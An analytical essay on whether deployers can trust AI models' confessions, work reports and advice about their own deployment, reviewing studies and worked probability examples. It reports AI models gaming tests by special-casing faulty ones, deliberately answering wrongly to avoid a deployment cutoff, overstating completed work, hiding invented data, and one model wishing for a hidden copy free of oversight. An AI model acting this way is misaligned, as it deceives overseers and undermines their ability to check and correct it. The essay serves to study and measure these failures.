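OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as inventing facts and cheating. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all runs, including those in which it did nothing wrong. The news site Quartz misreported this figure as the share of violations that the model failed to confess. That share would be higher, at 8.8% if the model broke its instructions in half of all runs and 44% if it did so in a tenth.

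*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that when the model misbehaved, it confessed at least half the time in 11 of 12 evaluations. The article also breaks down the combined results of five evaluations for hallucination (invented facts).

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% of runs | 2.9% of runs |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% of runs | 42.2% of runs |

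The model confessed in about 93% of the runs in which it hallucinated (39.2% of all runs out of 42.1%) and in about 21% of those in which it did not (11.0% out of 53.2%). A confession was therefore about 4.5 times as likely when the model had hallucinated as when it had not. The shares for the four combinations of hallucination and confession add up to only 95.3% of runs, so this likelihood ratio could be anywhere from 3.4 to 4.9, depending on where the missing runs belong.

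The model hallucinated in nearly half of these runs, far more often than most deployers would tolerate. Suppose a deployer's model hallucinates in 50 of 1,000 answers and confesses at the same rates. It would confess to about 47 of the 50 hallucinations, but also to about 196 of the 950 sound answers, so only 19% of its confessions would be correct. Only about three of the 757 answers without a confession would contain hallucinations. In this example, the reports would be most useful for deciding which answers don't need checking, provided the model kept the same error rates on the deployer's own tasks.

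### Why honesty should pay, and when it might not

OpenAI justifies the separate reward by arguing that telling the truth about a fault is usually easier than inventing a convincing lie. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hard programming task. If a model has a 10% chance of solving the task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, training for reward will favour fooling them. Even if the model could also fool the confession judge half the time by denying what it did, an honest confession would earn more if the judge accepted it more than half the time. That is likely because the model can point to the line of code that fooled the tests.

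An experiment with a judge that was bad at counting words supports this argument. The researchers used it to score both the model's answers and its confessions. During training, the model got better at fooling the judge with false word counts in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every failure to meet the required word counts. A wrong word count is unusually easy to prove, however, since the judge only has to count the words in a sentence that the confession identifies.

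The argument fails if the judge is more likely to accept a report that omits a fault than one that admits it. Suppose a fault is so subtle that the judge notices its omission only 2% of the time, and misunderstands and rejects 5% of truthful explanations of it. Omitting the fault then succeeds 98% of the time and admitting it 95%, so training would favour omitting it. The model could still look candid by admitting several small faults that the judge can easily verify.

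In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out when a reward of this general kind produces honesty. They trained small models to judge whether a program was correct. The verdict "correct" always earned a reward *b*, as if nobody could check it. The verdict "buggy" earned *r*, but only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed. If a program has a bug and the model's input exposes it with probability *p*, "buggy" earns *pr* on average. Honesty should therefore earn more than calling the program correct when *pr/b* is above 1. For example, if *p* is 0.7 and *b* is 1, *r* must be above about 1.43.

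No training run above that threshold ended with the model calling nearly every buggy program correct. In some runs slightly below it, the model also stayed honest, because practice made it better at finding inputs that worked. In a similar logic task where training had taught a model to bluff, a simple classifier could still read the right answer from the model's activations, even though the model had stopped reporting it.

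Too large a reward caused the opposite problem. At a ratio of 2, the two code models recognised correct programs about as often as before training. At a ratio of 3, they labelled only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. These models were judging supplied programs, not their own conduct, but a developer who rewards confessions too heavily could likewise get a model that reports faults in sound work. However, a judge that accepts "no faults" whenever it cannot find one rewards a claim it has not verified.

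The ML Safety Newsletter warns that if developers use confessions to train away misbehaviour, they remove models that misbehave and admit it, leaving those that hide it.

### Faults the model misses and reasons it leaves out

OpenAI found that when a model failed to confess a fault, it was almost always because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised that it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about the model's honesty, but the deployer still doesn't learn of the fault.

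Unnoticed mistakes are common in longer work. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested coding agents on extending software in stages. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent did not notice the earlier error. When the agent's own tests passed at the end of such a stage, the code passed the hidden tests only 24.5% of the time. An agent could report everything it had noticed and still leave most of these errors unreported.

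Training can make a model check its work more carefully, which may explain some of OpenAI's results. Barak and colleagues compared confessions from before and after a newer round of training. When the model had done nothing wrong, its reports were already mostly right and changed little. When it had misbehaved, it was more often unsure before the training and more likely afterwards to state that it had failed an instruction. The model may have become more honest, or it may have reviewed the transcript more thoroughly. Either would help a deployer, but thoroughness alone would give little reason to expect the model to be candid when it has something to hide.

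On one test, the trained model appeared to do worse. The researchers told it they would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer questions wrongly on purpose. In most of the apparent misses, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay under the limit.

The fixed format also limits what a confession can reveal. As Barak and colleagues point out, a model may answer developers' questions honestly and still not mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. The PocketOS agent's misuse of an access token would appear in a confession only if the model listed the proper use of credentials among its unstated instructions.

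Barak and colleagues suggest that a model may have an advantage over outsiders because it can still draw on the activations from its original answer while it writes the confession. They have not yet tested whether a model reports more accurately on its own transcripts than on another model's. Without that comparison, accurate confessions are not evidence of privileged access.

### The form of a confession without its content

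A model can learn what a confession sounds like even if it has no real fault to confess. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) studied confessions from models trained on the output of other models, including 14 in which researchers had implanted faults. The new models' confession rates varied greatly with the fault and the wording of the question. A control model, trained on the output of a model without an implanted fault, also confessed to specific and alarming goals, such as maximising user engagement and collecting data. These details came largely from the question.

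Specific detail is a poor sign that a confession is true. Developers need to test confession training on models without the fault, as Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) did in *Spilling the Beans*. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each one, the model answered a school-level question and then, when asked, said truthfully whether its answer was correct. Half of the answers were wrong.

The researchers then gave the model longer tasks, some with a hidden objective and an order to keep it secret. In one task, the model had to book flights for visitors but secretly use only American Airlines, even though its fares were much higher. The model always denied having a secret objective before the training, but nearly always admitted to one afterwards. When it had none, it falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of cases. Training the model to admit small factual errors had also led it to admit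 secret objectives, which are a quite different kind of fault.

The result is limited because the hidden objective was written in the model's instructions, where the model could read it when answering. The model also admitted to the objective whether or not it had achieved it, so the admission was evidence of its instructions rather than of what it had done. Another drawback is that the training deliberately taught the model to give some wrong answers.

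Training a model to report on its behaviour can also change that behaviour, as the experiments on self-prediction showed. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in a removable addition to the network. The addition is switched off while the model does its main work, so training it cannot alter that work. But this separation does not help the reporter detect mistakes that the model never noticed.

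### Routine reports and apologies

A deployer can judge an agent's report of its own faults much better when the software requests one after every task, in the same words, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Anyone who checks the tasks can then count the faults that the agent failed to report and the faults that it invented. An apology to an angry user may contain the same admission, such as "I changed the code to pass one test", but it usually follows a failure that the user has already found. There are no successful tasks to compare it with, so it usually has no known error rate.

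Asking a model for a report can lead it to disclose faults it had not mentioned. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave three Claude 5.5 models programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, because at least one test contained a wrong expected result. In 55 runs, a model passed anyway by writing a special case for the faulty test. Ghosh then asked for a final report on what the model had changed, why, and anything the user should know. All 55 reports disclosed the special case. Before that request, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of their 52 cheating runs, mostly because they had written no visible text. Haiku had mentioned it in two of its three.

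The request was neutral, and Ghosh had not trained the models to confess. The 55 runs do not rule out that the models would conceal such a shortcut about 5% of the time. The shortcut was also easy to report, since the model had just written it into a short file.

Ordinary reports on longer work are much less accurate. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them, 69% overstated the success of the work.

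One agent, for example, reported that it had fixed a database by adding code to create the missing tables, but the code discarded every command it was supposed to run. The agent discovered this only after the user restarted the server, saw the same errors and complained. The agent seems not to have known that the repair had failed, so a request for honesty would probably not have helped, but asking it to run the repair and show the result would have.

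The 37% figure is a share of reports, not of claims, and a long report has more chances to contain an error. It also counts reports with claims that may have been true but went beyond what the agent had checked.

An agent's admission of failure may be more reliable than its claim of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents built or improved other agents, nine final reports contradicted the records, and all nine claimed the work was complete. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a final version of a file it had never run. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the records, though with so few reports the true rate of false admissions could still be about 14%. These were routine reports, so the result doesn't show that an apology made under accusation is equally reliable.

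Concealment remained a problem at OpenAI after its work on confessions. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company disclosed six incidents of unexpected model behavior, including hidden mistakes and invented data. *当AI开始"撒谎"，OpenAI披露旗舰模型六起"异常行为*, an article by 李 on a Chinese financial news site, says that one model couldn't find the data it needed, made up plausible historical values, and didn't disclose this until asked directly. These models may not have had confession training, so the incidents do not show that it fails. OpenAI had presented the method as a proof of concept, and in January 2026 Barak and colleagues still described larger trials as future work.

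A deployer can measure the accuracy of routine reports from any agent, whatever its training. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks and admits a fault in 60 of them. The deployer checks all 60 and finds a real fault in 45, then checks a random 100 of the other 940 and finds an unreported fault in two. At that rate, about 19 of the 940 contain a fault, so the agent reported about 70% of its faults (45 out of 64). It also admitted a fault in about 1.6% of the tasks that had none. An admission is therefore about 44 times as likely on a task with a fault as on one without, which is its likelihood ratio.

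The estimate of 70% depends heavily on those two unreported faults. With a sample of 100, the true rate of unreported faults could be from 0.2% to 7%, so the agent could be reporting between 40% and 95% of its faults. To narrow that range, the deployer has to check more of the tasks for which the agent reported no fault.

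## Acting on a model's advice about its own use

The simplest advice an agent can give about its own use is whether it should attempt a task or hand it to a person or a stronger system. Whether that advice is right depends on the agent's chance of success and what success and failure are worth to the deployer.

### When an agent should attempt a task

Suppose the deployer gains *b* if the agent succeeds, loses *c* if it fails, and neither gains nor loses if it hands the task on. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, attempting the task is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. This is positive when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*), so the agent should attempt the task only above that threshold.

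If a successful database change is worth $10 and a failed one costs $190, using an agent pays off only if it succeeds more than 95% of the time. If an agent states 97% confidence, the deployer would expect to gain an average of $4 per task. But if the agent actually succeeds 85% of the time, the deployer loses an average of $20 per task. If a failure cost only $10, the threshold would be 50%, and the same overconfidence would not lead to a wrong decision. Overconfidence is therefore most dangerous when failures are expensive. Ruling it out also takes more evidence in those cases, since a deployer needs about 60 successes in a row to be fairly sure that an agent's success rate is above 95%.

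Handing over a task usually costs something, and the person or system that takes it can also fail. If they succeed with probability *q* and charge *k*, handing it over is better than letting the agent try when (*q* − *p*)(*b* + *c*) is greater than *k*. In the same example, a database administrator who succeeds 99% of the time and charges $6 is the better choice unless the agent's chance of success is above 96%.

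The deployer can also check the agent's proposed action before it runs. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) describes software that estimates the chance that a small model's next action will fail, then runs the action, checks it locally or passes the step to a larger model. The cutoffs between these options depend on the action's risk and the remaining budget. Suppose a check costs $5 and catches nine in ten failures before they do harm. The agent that succeeds 85% of the time then earns the deployer about $0.65 per task instead of losing $20.

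### Who should apply the threshold

Telling a model how bad a failure would be and letting it decide whether to act seems unreliable. *CATWAY* (2026), a proposal for robots that language models control, cites three relevant findings. In one study, stating a penalty for errors hardly changed how often models declined to answer. In another, it moved them in the right direction but left them far from the best policy. In a third, stating the consequences improved decisions about when to escalate mainly in models that reason before answering. *CATWAY* therefore has separate software decide before every action whether the robot may go ahead.

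Barkan and colleagues seem more optimistic. In their experiment with job offers, models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates of success, but did badly because those estimates were too high. However, every job had the same stakes, so the experiment did not test whether models respond properly when the stakes differ.

A deployer can avoid both problems by asking the model only for its confidence, correcting that figure against past results, and applying the threshold in ordinary software. When the consequences of failure change, the deployer only has to change the threshold.

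### Training a model to know when to hand on

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, asked models from six families, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, whether they would solve or delegate each of 490 maths questions. Every model chose to attempt more questions than it could answer correctly, and some chose to attempt nearly all 490.

The researchers then trained six open models to make this decision better. To find out what each model could do, they had it try every question five times. A maths question counted as solvable if at least one answer was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were. They compared two kinds of training:

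- In supervised finetuning, the model learned to reproduce the correct decision, in some versions after a written rationale.
- In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own reasoning and decision, and received a reward when the decision was correct.

Like training in self-prediction, this training could change the ability the model was reporting on, here its ability to solve problems. Models that learned to reproduce only the decision kept on average 34% of their ability in maths and 20% in science. During training, one of them, Qwen3-4B, got steadily better at predicting which science questions it could solve before training, and worse at predicting which ones it could still solve.

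Supervised training with rationales preserved 83% to 91% of the ability on average, and reinforcement learning preserved all of it. Gentler forms of supervised training could also preserve nearly all of it, but led to less accurate decisions.

After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B correctly decided whether to attempt the maths questions 88% of the time. A version trained on a stronger model's rationales decided correctly 79% of the time, although it attempted 82.4% of the questions and could solve 81.8%. Attempting every question would have been the right decision 81.8% of the time. An agent can therefore ask for help about as often as it needs to, but on the wrong tasks.

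Yang and colleagues also tested the decisions in practice. A small local model either answered a maths question itself or passed it to Qwen3-235B, a much larger model in the cloud.

| Who answers | Correct, with Qwen3-1.7B as local model | Correct, with Qwen3-4B as local model |
|---|---|---|
| Local model only | 60% | 69% |
| Local model decides, before training | 64% | 70% |
| Random choice, with as many cloud calls as the trained model | 65% | 72% |
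| Local model decides, after reinforcement learning | 73% | 80% |
| Cloud model only | 86% | 86% |

One trained model passed 20% of the questions to the cloud model and closed about half of the gap between the local and cloud models, while the other passed 15% and closed about two thirds. They beat random choice by eight points, entirely because they picked better questions to pass on. But the cloud model's 86% is far below the 95% that the database example requires. For work where failures are this serious, a deployer would need a person to do or check most of it.

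The training target also differed from what most deployers need, because it counted a maths question as solvable if the model got it right at least once in five attempts. A question that the model answers correctly 20% of the time has a 67% chance of meeting that standard, but a deployer who gets a single attempt will usually get a wrong answer. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for the expected result of one attempt, minus a price for each cloud call. On science questions, this worked better than the other practical methods they tried, but they had to train a separate model for each of four prices, whereas a well-calibrated probability could be used at any price.

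The trained models' decisions did contain some information about the particular model. On 722 programming problems, models trained only on maths or science tended to attempt the ones they could solve. The correlation between attempting a problem and solving it was 0.22 to 0.32, controlling for the success of OLMoE, a model from another laboratory. The correlation between attempting a problem and OLMoE's success on it was at most 0.09, controlling for the model's own success. Song and colleagues' objection applies here too, because OLMoE is not closely related to the trained models. Unlike an ordinary agent, the trained models had also learned from thousands of their own scored attempts.

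### What a model learns from users' reactions

An ordinary agent learns how well it is doing mostly from its users, who may accept bad work, object to good work or say nothing. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang et al., 2026) tested whether models can assess themselves from such feedback. Each of 18 models answered exam questions on 20 subjects, in sessions of 50 questions. A simulated user who was an expert in three of the subjects reacted to each answer. On the other subjects, the user might accept a wrong answer or express uncertainty. The model then read the history and estimated its accuracy in each subject.

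When the researchers gave the models their true accuracy figures, all 18 repeated them exactly. When the models had to estimate their accuracy from the history, their average error ranged from 16 percentage points for GPT-5.5 to 59 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Six models would have done better by guessing 50% for every subject. Fifteen made worse estimates with the history than without it.

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro counted well when every question had a correct verdict, with errors of about a point or less. When the researchers reversed 30% of the verdicts, the errors rose to 29 and 24 points. Missing feedback mattered more than wrong feedback. A simple count of the users' verdicts had an average error of about 15 points. Correcting the wrong verdicts reduced it to 11, and also filling in the missing ones reduced it to zero.

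An accurate record of a model's past results did not always improve forecasts either. In six set-ups where models could use tools, the researchers used a model's results on four questions per subject to predict its results on the next four. These predictions were better than ones based on the model's overall average in only two set-ups. Yin and colleagues used simulated users and mostly exam questions, so the errors could be quite a bit larger or smaller with real people and longer tasks.

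An agent that gives advice after an accident has much less evidence than a history of 50 answers would provide. It typically has one outcome, which the deployer is asking about because it was bad, and the reaction of someone who is upset. Suppose an agent has made 400 database changes with three failures, and then fails on the next one. Its observed failure rate rises from 0.75% to about 1%. But if the agent has no record of the earlier work, it has information about only one change, which failed. If it then advises that it should never change a database again, that advice can't reflect its failure rate.

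A deployer can learn more from an accident about the cost of failure than about its probability. If the deployer had assumed that a failed change costs $190 and learns from the damage that it can cost $1,990, the threshold rises from 95% to 99.5%. That may well justify withdrawing the agent.

### Models consulted about their own deployment

Advice can also go beyond single tasks and cover what access a model should have, who should supervise it and whether anyone should use it at all. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a formal consultation of this kind. After training Mythos 5, the company took four versions of it saved at different stages and interviewed each one ten times with a fixed set of questions. Anthropic told them it could not commit to acting on their answers.

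Only the last version answered questions about deployment. It consistently asked Anthropic to monitor it for repeated errors, to handle vulnerable users appropriately, and never to instruct it to deny being an AI. In all ten interviews it declined a hypothetical offer of full control over its own deployment. The most common request, made in all 30 interviews with the three later versions, was for Anthropic to make such consultations permanent. Anthropic presents the exercise as a small step towards respecting the model's wish to be consulted, not as a way to find out how to deploy it safely.

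The request for monitoring was sensible. The same document lists, among the model's shortcomings, one case where it reported a production release as healthy without checking enough and another where it said it had tested work from end to end when it had not. These cases would justify monitoring even if the model had asked Anthropic not to monitor it.

The model also cast doubt on its own answers. The later versions said they could not tell whether they really accepted their circumstances or whether training had made them say so. In three longer interviews, where the model could read internal documents about its development, it repeatedly said it had no privileged way to know whether it had morally relevant experiences.

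Long conversations could change the model's answers considerably. Anthropic selected three transcripts in which the model had drifted from its usual character under extended pressure. In one, it expressed a desire for a hidden copy of itself that would run without Anthropic's oversight. Such drift was rare in Anthropic's tests, but a deployer who argues with an agent for hours after an accident may create similar conditions.

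Advice from a different model can be easier to use. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview review the draft of its alignment assessment. The review pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested whether Opus 4.8 was gaming its training. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and agreed that better measurements would be desirable. Anthropic could check this criticism against its own list of evaluations, so it did not have to trust the reviewer.

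The reviewer's general approval of the draft is harder to verify. A LessWrong post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, objects that the evaluating models came largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. A deployer who wants a second opinion on an agent's advice should therefore ask a model from another developer.

### Good advice from a source without authority

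Suppose an agent deletes a database and then says, "Do not give me production access." This may be excellent advice, for reasons any engineer could give. An agent that works on a test copy does not need access to the live database, and removing that access prevents another such deletion, whatever caused the first.

The deployer can make this decision without the agent's opinion. If production access saves $200 of work a month and a deletion would cost $500,000, the access is worth keeping only if the chance of a deletion is below 0.04% a month. Showing that the risk is that low would take about 7,500 months without a deletion. The deployer should remove the access, even if the agent insists that it won't repeat the mistake.

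The source of the advice matters more when following it would be expensive. Suppose an agent that handles thousands of refunds a month makes one bad mistake and then produces a recommendation to stop using it for refunds. The advice could be worth the cost if it reflects information about the agent that the company doesn't have. The company can test for this by seeing whether the advice changes with the question, the session and the model.

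It first asks again in neutral words, for example "What should this agent be allowed to do with refunds, and why?" It puts the question to fresh copies of the agent, each with the log of the incident. It then gives other copies a log of ordinary work in which nothing went wrong. Finally, it gives the incident log to a model from another developer and asks the same question about the agent. Each version needs repeating, because a single answer could be chance. The results might look like this:

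| Who answers | Question | Log | Advises stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Original, accusing | Incident | 19 of 20 |
| The agent | Neutral | Incident | 12 of 20 |
| The agent | Neutral | Ordinary work | 10 of 20 |
| Another developer's model | Neutral | Incident | 12 of 20 |

In this example, the accusing wording of the question prompts much of the advice to stop. Asked neutrally, the agent recommends stopping almost as often when nothing has gone wrong as when something has, and the other model recommends it just as often. The company has learned that language models tend to be cautious about refunds, which may be worth considering, but it has learned almost nothing about this agent.

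The advice to stop might rest on something specific to the agent if the agent had given it only after the incident, however the company worded the question, and the other model had not given it. The advice could still be wrong. Suppose the agent says it misreads refund requests written in Portuguese. The company can test this by comparing the agent's error rates on a few hundred old requests in Portuguese and a few hundred in English. If the rates are about the same, the company has no reason to withdraw the agent from Portuguese requests in particular.
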